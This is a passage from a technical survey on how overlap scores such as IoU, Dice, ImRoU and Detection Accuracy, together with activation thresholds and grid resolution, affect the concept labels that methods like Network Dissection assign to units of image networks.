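| Neutral | Volumetric similarity, global consistency error, intraclass correlation, probabilistic distance |
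| Recommended | Hausdorff distance, average distance, Mahalanobis distance |

The three recommended measures all use distances between the masks. The table conflicts with the paper's text, which recommends kappa and the adjusted Rand index, both corrected for chance agreement, when structures are small. This is probably because small structures cause two problems. Correcting for chance stops the large background from inflating the score, but it does not distinguish a near miss from a distant one.

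Taha and Hanbury also ranked 4,833 segmentations of organs, bones and other structures with 16 of the measures. The rankings by Dice and by the distance measures agreed less as overlap fell. The choice of measure therefore matters most when overlap is low, as it usually is when researchers label units.

### Imbalance, shape and number

Like size, prevalence (the share of cases that are positive) affects many scores. Reinke and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects 90% of positive cases and correctly rejects 80% of negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 at any prevalence, but its IoU is 0.88 if 90% of cases are positive, 0.75 if half are, and 0.04 if only 1% are. At 1%, there are so many negative cases that false alarms outnumber correct detections by 22 to 1. Reinke and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores that depend on prevalence between datasets where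 it differs.

Overlap scores also ignore shape. Taha and Hanbury compare a star with a circle, and then with a slightly rotated copy of itself, choosing the sizes so that the overlap is the same. Every score based on overlap is then the same for both pairs. This matters in radiotherapy, where missing a branch of a tumour can allow the cancer to return.

When an image contains several objects, an overlap score does not measure how many the program has found. Suppose a scan shows three tumours of 100 pixels each. One program outlines a single tumour perfectly and misses the other two, so its IoU is 100/300, or 0.33. Another marks 20 pixels of each tumour, so its IoU is 60/300, or 0.20. Reinke and Maier-Hein point out that the second program would be far more valuable to a doctor, although its score is lower.

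If the objects differ in size, the largest can determine the overlap score almost alone. A program that finds one large lesion and misses three small ones can easily score higher than a program that finds the three small ones and misses the large one.

### The remedies and their costs

Boundary distances give credit for near misses by measuring how far apart two outlines are. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either mask to the nearest point in the other. For the shifted square it is one pixel, whatever the square's size. The normalised surface distance is the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other outline. With a tolerance of one pixel, it gives a perfect score to the two annotators whose IoU was 0.5.

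The Hausdorff distance is very sensitive to stray pixels. In the illustrated collection by Reinke and colleagues, a single wrongly annotated pixel raises it to 11.3 pixels, although Dice is still 0.95. Using the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum reduces this to 2.3. Scores based on outlines can miss a large hole in the middle of a mask, and most are undefined if one mask is empty. The normalised surface distance also requires choosing a tolerance.

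**Scoring per lesion.** If the aim is to find every lesion, researchers can count lesions instead of pixels. They match predicted lesions to reference lesions, decide which matches are close enough to be hits, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. In the example with three tumours, the second program would get three hits and the first only one.

The number of hits depends on how much overlap counts as a hit. If any overlap is enough, a program can succeed by marking huge areas, but requiring a high IoU brings back the problem with small structures. Counting hits also requires a reference that separates neighbouring objects, and it doesn't measure how well each object is outlined.

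Network Dissection adds up pixels over all images before it computes IoU. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) advises against this for segmentation because pixels from the same image are highly correlated. It recommends computing a score for each image and then combining the scores, which stops images with large structures from dominating the overall score.

An average Dice score can still hide poor results on small structures. In one example from the illustrated collection, a program scores 0.99, 0.91 and 0.96 on three images with large structures and 0.40 on an image with a small one. The average of 0.82 is a poor summary of performance on either size, so the researchers recommend also reporting results by size.

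The light switches from the previous section show the same limitation. Each of 1,000 images contains a 10-pixel switch, and a unit is active on 1,000 switch pixels and 4,000 others. Suppose the 4,000 are spread evenly, four to an image. If the unit covers one pixel of every switch, its IoU is 1/14, or 0.07, in every image. If it covers 100 switches completely and misses the rest, its IoU is 10/14, or 0.71, in 100 images and zero in the other 900. The average and the pooled IoU are 0.07 in both cases, and only the per-image scores differ.

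Images without the structure, such as scans of healthy patients, also complicate scoring. If both masks are empty, IoU is zero divided by zero, and researchers must decide whether to skip the image or assign it a value. In concept labelling, most images lack any given concept, so this decision can determine the result. The beach in the earlier example appears in 10 of the 1,000 images. If the unit covers a tenth of the beach in each, its average IoU is 0.1 over the images with a beach but 0.001 over all images. The first average excludes the unit's activity in all other images, and the second is low mainly because beaches are rare.

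Patients with multiple sclerosis differ greatly in lesion load, the share of the brain scan that consists of lesions. Dice tends to be higher for patients with a higher load. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduced normalised Dice, which is meant to remove this tendency, and *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (Raina, Molchanova and colleagues, 2023) tested it in detail.

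The idea starts from a program that marks the entire scan as lesion. It detects every lesion, and its precision equals the lesion load, so it automatically does better on patients with more lesions. Normalised Dice rescales the false positives so that this program would have the same precision, *r*, for every patient. The formula is

normalised Dice = 2 / (2 + *kp* + *n*), with *k* = *h* × (1/*r* − 1).

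Here *p* is the number of false positives and *n* is the number of missed pixels, each divided by the number of correctly marked pixels. *h* is the ratio of lesion to background pixels in the reference. When a patient's lesion load equals *r*, *k* is 1 and the formula gives ordinary Dice.

Raina and colleagues set *r* to 0.001, roughly the average lesion load in their training data, and tested two networks on 59 scans. The rank correlation between score and lesion load fell from 0.48 to 0.06 for one network and from 0.58 to 0.11 for the other.

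This is strong evidence that the correction removes the association with lesion load, but it doesn't show that the whole association was bias. Small lesions may be harder to outline, in which case normalised Dice also hides a real weakness of the programs. The correction is exact only for a program that marks everything, and someone has to choose *r*.

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend different scores for different tasks. Researchers first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice. It covers the kind of problem, what the user cares about, the structures in the images, the dataset and the program's output. They then follow a flowchart from the fingerprint to a set of scores. For segmentation, the default is an overlap score plus a boundary score, but researchers leave out the overlap score if the structures are consistently small and the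 reference may be inaccurate.

The framework came out of a Delphi process with 73 experts, five workshops and nine surveys. Every component reached the required 75% agreement, and at most 7% of the experts disagreed with any of them. But Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring whether one set of scores is better than another, so the recommendations rest on expert judgement and worked cases. They also produce several scores, which leaves open how to pick a winner when the scores conflict.

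### Fixed targets and competing targets

A segmentation competition scores every program on the same lesions, so a small lesion lowers everyone's score and its size does not by itself favour any program. If one program is off by one pixel and another by two, the first scores higher on both a 3-pixel square (0.50 to 0.20) and a 50-pixel square (0.96 to 0.92).

The size effect cancels only partly, because programs can make different errors on different lesions. Suppose two square lesions are 3 and 50 pixels wide, and two programs misplace them sideways as follows.

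| | Error on small lesion | Error on large lesion | Average IoU | Pooled IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Program B | 2 pixels | none | 0.60 | 0.995 |

Program A wins if researchers average over lesions, and program B wins if they pool the pixels.

When researchers label a unit, the roles are reversed, because the unit's mask is fixed and researchers compare concepts against it. Concepts differ in size, so the size effect directly affects their ranking. Suppose an image contains a 50-by-50-pixel door and, elsewhere, a 3-by-3-pixel light switch. A unit responds to both, with each response shifted one pixel to the right. The IoU is 0.96 for "door" and 0.002 for "light switch". The unit detects both objects equally well, but nearly all of its active pixels are on the door. Counting objects instead of pixels would give the two labels the same score,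 with one hit and one false alarm each.

The warning about comparing datasets with different prevalences applies more strongly to labeling units. Medical researchers can often avoid such comparisons by testing all programs on the same data, but choosing a label for a unit always means comparing scores for concepts of different prevalence.

Object size also affects IoU. If a unit that responds only to switches and a unit that responds only to doors were each off by one pixel, their IoUs would be 0.50 and 0.96. Both pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, but a reader might conclude that the door unit is a much better detector.

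Normalised Dice was designed to compare targets of different sizes, so it is a natural candidate for this job. If we treat the concept as the lesion and the unit's mask as the prediction, the score for an unrelated concept works out to

2 / (1/*a* + 1/*r*),

where *a* is the activation rate. Prevalence has dropped out, so every unrelated concept has the same chance level. In the earlier example with "grey" and "lamp", setting *r* to 0.005 gives a chance level of 0.005, a score of 0.006 for "grey" and a score of 0.049 for "lamp". Normalised Dice therefore chooses "lamp", as correlation does.

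But the correction scores narrow labels too highly. With the same settings, a concept that lies entirely inside the unit's mask and fills only 2% of it scores 0.67, the same as a concept that covers the whole mask and an equal area outside it. Ordinary Dice gives the narrow concept 0.04 and the broad one 0.67. The narrow concept leaves 98% of the unit's activity unexplained, so a labelling method needs the penalty that the correction removes.

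### A unit has no duty to outline an object

People build segmentation programs to reproduce an expert's outline, so any departure from the outline is an error. Ordinary units aren't trained to reproduce outlines. Like the airplane unit in VGG-16, a unit that responds only to dogs' faces may detect dogs well despite a low IoU with "dog".

Boundary distances are therefore much less useful for labelling units than for judging segmentations. The edge of a unit's mask depends on the activation threshold and on how the researcher enlarged a coarse grid, so its distance from a dog's outline is weak evidence of what the unit represents. Near misses are also more ambiguous for units. If a program marks the pixels next to a lesion, it has probably found the lesion and placed it badly. If a unit is active next to a lamp, it may be responding to the lamp with poor spatial precision or to the table underneath.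 A score that gives credit for proximity would not distinguish between the lamp and the table.

Scoring per object transfers better because it measures whether the unit responds to each dog, not whether it covers the whole dog. Researchers who study protein models do something similar when they score features by protein domain. But per-object scoring works only for concepts that come in separate objects. There is no obvious way to count instances of "grey", and a scene label such as "bedroom" applies to the whole image.

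This also limits how far the problem fingerprint can help. Maier-Hein and colleagues would treat "dog" as a detection problem, "bedroom" as a classification of whole images and "grey" as a segmentation problem, with different scores for each. They also allow different scores within one scan, such as one for a liver's vessels and another for its tissue. That works because the two scores don't have to be compared with each other. Network Dissection, however, chooses a unit's label by comparing the scores of all these concepts, so the scores have to be comparable.

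## Choosing the activation threshold and resolution

Researchers set the activation rate when they pick a threshold, and both the chance level and the ceiling of IoU depend on that rate. They also decide how to lay a coarse grid of activations over a detailed label map. They make both decisions before computing any score, and either can change which concept the method reports.

### What a looser threshold does

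Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. (Several papers write this as the "top 0.005 percentile", which literally means a threshold a hundred times stricter.) In their 2017 follow-up, Zhou and colleagues varied the share from 0.25% to 4% in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. A stricter threshold gave fewer object labels, because the smaller masks missed some objects. A looser threshold, or none, gave more labels for colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit was selective for paintings and another for horses at the usual threshold, but "brown" had the highest IoU for both at loose thresholds.

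Zhou and colleagues conclude that both units are also sensitive to brown in general. They may be right, but a looser threshold would raise the agreement score for "brown" even if the units were not sensitive to it. In this invented example, horses cover 0.4% of pixels and brown covers 10%. The unit is unrelated to brown, and it covers five-eighths of the horse pixels at the strictest threshold and all of them at the looser ones.

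| Activation rate | IoU with "horse" | IoU with "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.071 |

At an activation rate of 0.1, "brown" has a higher IoU than "horse" by chance alone. If the threshold is so low that the unit counts as active everywhere, its IoU with any concept equals the concept's prevalence, so the most prevalent concept always scores highest.

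Some researchers set the threshold without using a quantile. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) counts a neuron as active on an image if its activation is at least 80% of its own maximum. Under this rule, the activation rate can vary between neurons, and a single extreme image can change a neuron's rate. For six automatically labelled neurons, the share of non-matching images that passed the threshold ranged from 34% to 66%. One neuron labelled "restaurants" was active on 55% of restaurant images and 59% of other images.

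### Five ranges instead of one threshold

A high threshold also ignores most of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to split each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. Each range has its own mask, in which a pixel is active only if its value lies within the range. For each mask, they searched for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU.

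Their main experiments used the last layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise places.

| Range | Mean IoU | Explained share | Detected share | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

A range is "unspecialised" if it received a label such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" or "Black OR Blue OR Sky". The same few labels recurred across many units, so the range with the highest mean IoU has the least informative labels.

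As a control, La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, and all five activation ranges received labels of this kind. They call these "default labels", meaning those the search returns when activations are random. The control is imperfect because an untrained unit still responds to its input. Pairing each unit's activation masks with other images would be a stricter test.

Default labels don't always belong to the weakest range. The ResNet-18 layer ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so values near zero fall into range 1. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU, so values near zero fall in the middle. In that layer, 95% of the labels in range 3 were unspecialised, compared with 60% and 30% in the neighbouring ranges and 5% at each end. Mean IoU was also highest near the middle, at 0.26 for ranges 2 and 3, and fell to 0.14 and 0.11 at the ends.

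Strongly negative activations in DenseNet-161 thus usually had specific labels too, and a threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% would never find them.

### Why default labels score so well

If a unit is unrelated to every concept, the marginal rule favours the label that covers the most area. The search can combine only three concepts. Because each pixel has only one colour, three common colours don't overlap, and few other combinations cover more area. This holds at any activation rate, which is consistent with the finding that every activation range in an untrained network received default labels.

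We can only infer that the same explanation applies to the IoU of 0.27 in trained networks, because La Rosa and colleagues do not report the activation rate of each range. Later results support this inference. For open-vocabulary explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin kept the five ranges but replaced human annotations with masks from segmentation models that accept any list of concepts. In one test, they used Pascal VOC images and 50 units from a network trained on places. These are the averages for the weakest range.

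| Source of the concept masks | Explained share | Detected share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SED | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| OpenSeed | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When a label is unrelated to a unit's activation, the detected share equals the activation rate and the explained share equals the label's prevalence. Here the detected share barely changes while the explained share grows almost sixfold. The units are probably active on about 37% of pixels in this range, and the labels probably have little to do with where they activate. If so, IoU more than triples only because the labels cover more of the images.

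If a unit has an activation rate of 0.37, a concept with a prevalence of 0.01 can reach an IoU of at most 0.027, even when the unit is active on all of the concept's pixels, so a label this specific cannot be the highest-scoring one.

The segmentation model can change the score in the same way. Most of these models must assign one of the listed concepts to every pixel, so pixels showing anything not on the list enlarge the area given to some other concept. MasQCLIP is an exception because it includes a "background" class by default. On the ADE20K dataset, its mean IoU in the weakest range was 0.11, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for the other sources on the same units. In the strongest range, its score of 0.075 was unremarkable.

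The default label also depends on the masks. In the weakest range, it was "building" with human annotations and "person" with CAT-Seg. The two sets of masks still shared 86% and 91% of their concepts in the two weakest ranges, but only 56% in the strongest. Agreement between two sets of masks is therefore weak evidence that a label is informative.

Default labels can also distort comparisons between methods. The clustered method has an average IoU of 0.15 across the five ranges, compared with 0.08 for three-concept formulas at the usual threshold and 0.05 for Network Dissection. La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two weakest ranges raise this average. The strongest range, which most closely matches the usual threshold, scores 0.09. The average fell to 0.09 with 10 ranges and 0.07 with 15, as expected with smaller masks.

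La Rosa and Gilpin's work on optimal explanations reports that unspecialised ranges also slow the search for the best formula, because many combinations score nearly the same. They suggest using the faster, approximate search for such units. They also compared DenseNet's strongest range with the top 0.5% of activations. The approximate search missed the best formula for 33% of units with the wider range and 39% with the narrower one. A quarter of the misses with the wider range had the right concepts joined in the wrong way, while none of those with the narrower range did.

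### Is it only the size of the mask?

La Rosa and colleagues also lowered a single threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Across 100 units, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. They concluded that larger masks alone could not explain this change. In their view, units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation.

One of their arguments is mistaken. They argue that a looser threshold also increases the overlap with small concepts, whose IoU should approach 1 faster than that of large ones. But once the unit's mask is larger than the concept, any further growth lowers the highest IoU it can reach, as with "horse" above.

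In Broden, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object, so its prevalence is far higher. The argument that colours and objects cover similar areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways omits this difference in frequency if "area" means a concept's size within an image.

Their third argument is much stronger. They repeated the test with ranges of the same size that started from the weakest positive activations, and got a different mix of labels. Masks of equal size have the same chance level and ceiling for any given concept, so size cannot explain this difference. Which activations the mask contains therefore affects the labels, but size could still have a large effect as the threshold loosens.

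Weak activations also affect the network's predictions. When La Rosa and colleagues masked out the top 0.5% of activations, 12.9% of predictions changed. Masking out range 1 changed 9.7%, and masking out any of the other ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. This is a good reason to study the whole range of activations, but it is little evidence of how much an individual weak activation matters, because the ranges may contain very different numbers of activations.

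The choice of activation range also affects how many units seem to respond to unrelated things. Earlier work, which used only the highest activations, put the share at 31%. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 units across all five ranges and judged that about 85% seemed to respond to unrelated things, though they call this judgement subjective. One unit had labels involving a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges.

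### Laying a coarse grid over fine labels

Other units received more specific labels as their activation increased. One, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation. They also observed that weaker activations tend to surround the objects that stronger ones detect.

Part of this pattern may come from enlarging the activation grid, because bilinear interpolation creates a ring of intermediate values around every peak. For a unit that responds only to horses, the middle range of activations could then fall on the surrounding grass and fences.

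The grid also limits the scores of small concepts. With standard images, the last layer of ResNet-18 has a 7 by 7 grid. On a label map of 112 by 112 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 256. If researchers enlarge the grid by copying each value across its cell, a 64-pixel concept inside one active cell has an IoU of at most 64/256, or 0.25, no matter how reliably the unit detects it.

Bilinear interpolation allows smaller masks, but their size then depends on the strength of the response. Suppose one grid point is active, its neighbours are all zero, and the threshold is a share *t* of the peak value. The number of pixels above the threshold is about

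1,024 × (1 − *t* + *t* ln *t*).

| Threshold as a share of the peak | Pixels in the mask |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 157 |
| 0.25 | 413 |

The mask is about as large as the 64-pixel concept when the unit's peak activation is one and a half times the threshold. If the unit responds more strongly to the same object, the mask becomes larger than the object and the IoU falls.

As a result, the activation rate can also differ from the intended 0.5%. Network Dissection finds its threshold on the coarse grid but applies it to the enlarged map, where an isolated peak may cover more or less than one cell. Zhou and colleagues add that the enlarged map may be misaligned by a few pixels, because units are not always centred on the image region they respond to. This shift matters most for small concepts.

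Researchers can instead shrink the labels to the size of the grid. This avoids estimating values between grid points, but they must then decide when a cell contains a concept.

| Rule for a cell | What happens to a 64-pixel square |
|---|---|
| The concept fills more than half of it | It always disappears |
| The concept covers the pixel at its centre | It survives about a quarter of the time |
| The concept touches it | It survives but grows to between one and four cells |
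| Record the share that the concept fills | Its total area stays the same, but the mask is no longer yes/no |

Enlarging the activations is usually better when the vocabulary includes small objects and parts. It lowers the scores of small concepts, but researchers can compare a low score with the maximum possible for that concept, whereas they can't recover a concept that has disappeared. Recording shares works well with correlation, which doesn't need yes/no masks.

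La Rosa and Gilpin note that an open-vocabulary segmentation model stores a value for every concept at every pixel, so generating label maps at a higher resolution leaves memory for fewer concepts.

### Which threshold to use

A fixed quantile gives all units roughly the same activation rate, so a given concept has roughly the same chance level and ceiling for every unit. This makes it a good choice for comparing units or networks. Its main weakness is that it sets a low ceiling for widespread concepts such as "grey".

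Tuning the threshold for each unit and concept solves this problem but favors common concepts. Lowering the threshold until a unit is active everywhere gives an IoU equal to the fraction of pixels the concept covers. If researchers choose the threshold with the highest IoU, a concept that covers 40% of pixels will therefore score at least 0.4 for every unit. Tuning is reasonable for measuring how well a unit detects one concept if the final score comes from images not used for tuning, but it's a poor way to choose between concepts unless the score corrects for prevalence.

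The best threshold also depends on the score. Lowering the threshold raises IoU if the odds that a newly active location lies on the concept exceed the current IoU. It raises balanced accuracy if those odds exceed *c* / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the concept's prevalence. For a concept with a prevalence of 0.01 and a current IoU of 0.1, the odds must exceed 0.1 to improve IoU but only about 0.01 to improve balanced accuracy. A threshold tuned for balanced accuracy can therefore be far too low for IoU.

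Using several ranges describes a unit more fully and can reveal specific responses to weak or negative activations. La Rosa and colleagues prefer clusters to ranges with equal shares of the activations, because equal shares can split the response to one concept between two masks. With either method, IoU values from different ranges are not comparable. The default label's score at the same activation rate is a sensible baseline for each range.

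Researchers can also avoid choosing a threshold by computing correlation or AUROC on the raw activations. But Pearson correlation can depend heavily on a few very strong activations. AUROC, with the concept labels as ground truth, weights every location equally, so the result depends largely on the weak activations that make up most of a typical unit's activity.

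## Choosing an overlap score for labels located in the image

Most vocabularies mix scene labels, which cover every pixel of an image, with object and part labels, which may cover very few. IoU ranks them together.

Suppose a unit's activity forms a 7 by 7 grid, and the unit is active in 4 of the 49 cells of every bedroom image and nowhere else. The label "bedroom" covers all 49 cells of each bedroom image, so the IoU is 4/49, or about 0.08. The score is the same whether the 4 cells always lie on a pillow or are scattered at random. "Bedroom" can still be the highest-scoring label, because most labels score no better.

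### How often scene labels win

Harth (2022), in *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, measured how much the choice of score affects the number of scene labels. Harth used images from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden, and 512 units from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. Each unit had a 7 by 7 grid of cells per image and was active in 0.5% of all cells. Harth shrank the annotations to the same grid, counting a concept as present in a cell if it filled at least 100 of the cell's 256 pixels. Because a scene label covers the whole image, it was present in all 49 cells or in none.

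Each unit received a formula of three concepts joined by "and", "or" or "and not". The search method is the beam search from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020). It scores each concept on its own and keeps the few best. It then combines each of these with every other concept, again keeps the few best, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Harth also tried an extended search with three spatial operators. One limits a concept to cells near another concept, one limits it to images that contain another concept, and one widens a concept into neighbouring cells. Harth ran both searches once with IoU and once with a new score, ImRoU. Each unit got three labels, and the table shows how many units had each number of scene labels.

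| Score and search | No scenes | One | Two | Three | Scenes as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, standard | 52 | 146 | 196 | 118 | 58% |
| IoU, extended | 120 | 197 | 136 | 59 | 42% |
| ImRoU, standard | 331 | 153 | 23 | 5 | 14% |
| ImRoU, extended | 398 | 100 | 14 | 0 | 8% |

Scenes make up about 43% of the concepts annotated in these images. With the standard search, IoU gives more scene labels than a random draw from this vocabulary would, and ImRoU gives far fewer. Switching from IoU to ImRoU raises the number of units without any scene label from 52 to 331, so it must have changed the formulas of at least 279 units (54%).

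### Subtracting the overlap expected within each image

ImRoU stands for "intersection minus random intersection over union". Suppose a unit is active in *n* cells of an image and a label covers *m* cells. If the label's cells lay at random within that image, they would overlap with the unit in *nm*/49 cells on average. This is the random intersection. The score is

ImRoU = (total overlap − *r* × total random intersection) / total union,

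where each total runs over all images and *r* is a number that the researcher picks. Harth then divides the result by the highest value that any mask could reach for the unit. This step does not affect how the labels of a single unit rank, so the examples below leave it out.

In Harth's illustration, a unit is active in 14 cells of a 49-cell image, a label covers 21, and the two overlap in 7. The random intersection is 14 × 21 / 49 = 6, so the overlap is only one cell larger than chance. The union is 28 cells, which gives an IoU of 0.25. With *r* = 0.75, the numerator falls to 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 and the score to 0.09.

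This correction differs from subtracting the chance level of IoU, because that chance level depends on totals over the whole dataset. If 2% of images are bedrooms, the chance level for the invented bedroom unit is 0.0015, so subtracting it hardly changes the score of 0.08. The unit's correlation with the label is 0.28, again regardless of where the cells lie. Both scores count activity in the right images as agreement, whereas correcting with the random intersection removes some or all of that contribution and leaves the agreement about position.

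A scene label covers all 49 cells, so its random intersection is *n*, the same as its actual overlap. Its ImRoU is therefore (1 − *r*) times its IoU. With *r* = 1, every scene label scores zero, even for a unit that is active across the whole of every bedroom image and nowhere else. Harth considers this undesirable and uses 0.75, which leaves every scene label with a quarter of its IoU. The value is a judgement about how much a label should gain from being right about the image when it gives no information about position, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.5 or 0.9.

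The judgement can change the label. Suppose every bedroom image contains a bed that fills 10 cells, and no other image contains a bed. If the bedroom unit's 4 active cells were placed at random, an average of 0.82 cells would fall on the bed. The table shows how many of the 4 must fall on the bed for "bed" to outscore "bedroom".

| Score | Active cells needed on the bed, on average |
|---|---|
| IoU | 1.06 |
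| ImRoU, *r* = 0.75 | 0.88 |
| ImRoU, *r* = 1 | 0.82 |

If an average of 0.9 cells fell on the bed, ImRoU at *r* = 0.75 would return "bed", even though more than three-quarters of the unit's activity lies elsewhere and the overlap is only about 10% above chance. ImRoU can therefore replace a reliable scene label with one for an object that has little to do with the unit.

### Were the scene labels wrong?

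Harth's main argument against the scene labels is that the units are active in only a small part of the image. Units with three scene labels were active in 5.3% of images, and units with none in 5.5%. At an activation rate of 0.5%, a unit has about four and a half active cells in each image where it is active. The distribution of active cells per image was also almost the same in both groups. A label that covers all 49 cells clearly describes poorly where these units are active.

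It may still be a good description of when they are active. A unit might respond to a pillow in a bedroom but not to one on a sofa, so "pillow" alone would be too broad. The position of the activity also barely affects how the network uses it. ResNet-18 averages each unit in this layer over all 49 cells before predicting the scene, so a small patch of activity can count as evidence for "bedroom" wherever it appears.

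Scene labels may also stand in for concepts that the vocabulary lacks. Harth asked two people to learn the behaviour of four units and then draw where each would be active in 60 new images. They beat the extended search on all four units, by about 27% on average. Their descriptions included "where you would sit on a bed" and "the area where you can sit and reach a table". Broden has no label for either, and a search limited to Broden might well return "bedroom" or "dining room" instead. The study is too small to show how common such units are.

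The extended search provides some support for this explanation. Its spatial operators can describe positions more precisely, and under IoU they reduced the share of scene labels from 58% to 42%. Harth suggests that better formulas may reduce reliance on scene labels without changing the score.

### Why longer formulas score higher

IoU also favours long formulas. In the same layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, Mu and Andreas found that the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and barely rose with longer formulas.

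Sometimes the longer formula is clearly better. One unit's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with a three-concept formula and 0.17 with a ten-concept formula. The ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, which suggests that the unit responds to sports grounds in general and that "bullring" was misleading.

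The best score cannot fall as the maximum formula length grows, because the shorter formulas remain candidates. By the marginal rule, a label's IoU of 0.059 rises if the formula adds any region where the unit is active on at least 6% of the pixels, or uses "and not" to remove any region where the unit is active on 5% or less. With about 1,100 concepts to choose from, the search can nearly always find one that raises the score.

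*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) confirmed that in each of four networks, the three-concept formula had a higher IoU than the best single concept for at least 99.8% of units. Because the longer formula almost always has a higher IoU, the increase is little evidence that the additional concepts describe the unit.

Reading the formulas helps only to a degree. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, but for 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, Mu and Andreas interpreted "cradle or autobus or fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden does not label. This interpretation may be correct, but people are good at finding a common theme after the fact, so it should be tested on new images of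 vertical rails.

### Detection Accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues proposed a different score, Detection Accuracy, for comparing short and long labels. It is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit is active somewhere on the concept. It measures how consistently the unit detects the concept, not how much of the concept the unit covers.

In ResNet-18, the single concept had higher Detection Accuracy than the three-concept formula for 56% of units, and the formula had the higher score for 43%. In AlexNet, the single concept scored higher for 38% of units and the formula for 61%. As the ResNet-18 formulas grew to ten concepts, their average IoU rose but their average Detection Accuracy generally fell.

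Makinwa and colleagues take this as evidence that Detection Accuracy rewards a longer formula only when the extra concepts are useful. But part of the effect is arithmetic. If two concepts appear in different images, the Detection Accuracy of "A or B" is a weighted average of their separate scores, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. A unit that detects swimming pools in 90% of images and bathtubs in 80% would score higher with "swimming pool" than with "swimming pool or bathtub", although the longer label describes it better.

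This became a problem when the team used Detection Accuracy to choose labels from the formulas with the highest IoU, because 438 of the 512 ResNet-18 units then received a single concept. The score worked better as a stopping rule. When they chose the formula by IoU and ended the search once another concept no longer improved Detection Accuracy, 245 units had a single concept. The team inspected these units and judged that the concept captured the theme of the usual three-concept formula for 179 of them.

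The team also found that Detection Accuracy was more closely linked to the network's performance than IoU was. For each unit, they measured how often the network predicted the scene correctly in images where the unit was active and the label was present. Across ResNet-18 units with single-concept labels, this accuracy correlated at 0.58 with Detection Accuracy but only 0.04 with IoU. With three-concept labels, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.12.

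These results show that Detection Accuracy carries information about the network's predictions, but a label can be informative about predictions without being the best description of the unit. The network's task is to recognise scenes, and many of the labels are scenes. A unit that is active in nearly every bedroom image may only indicate that bedrooms are easy for the network to recognise.

Detection Accuracy does not solve the problem of scene labels either. A single active location anywhere on the concept counts as a detection, so large concepts are easier to detect by accident. A typical unit in Harth's experiment is active somewhere in 5.5% of images, but in any given cell only 0.5% of the time. If the unit is unrelated to the concept, its expected Detection Accuracy is 0.055 for a scene label and 0.005 for an object that fills one cell. The score also ignores activity outside the concept,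 so a unit that is active everywhere would score 1 for every concept in the vocabulary. Detection Accuracy is useful for checking how reliably a unit responds, but it is a poor way to choose between concepts of different sizes.

The meaning of "detection accuracy" has also changed. La Rosa and colleagues use it for the detected share and call the version that counts images "samples coverage". For the invented bedroom unit, detection accuracy in their sense is 0.08 and samples coverage is 1.

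### Removing errors from the search

A strange label may come from the search as well as the score, because beam search can miss a formula whose parts score badly on their own.

In their work on optimal explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. It uses the fact that a pixel with only one label has a known effect on every formula. For pixels with several labels, the algorithm works out the best and worst cases, which give upper and lower limits on the IoU of all formulas that begin in a particular way. If the upper limit for one group is below the lower limit for another, the algorithm discards the first group without scoring its members.

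This takes about an hour and a half per unit on Broden, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search. Scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours. The table compares the results with those of beam search, for formulas of up to three concepts.

| Network | Units where beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for those units, beam search | Average IoU for those units, optimal search |
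|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

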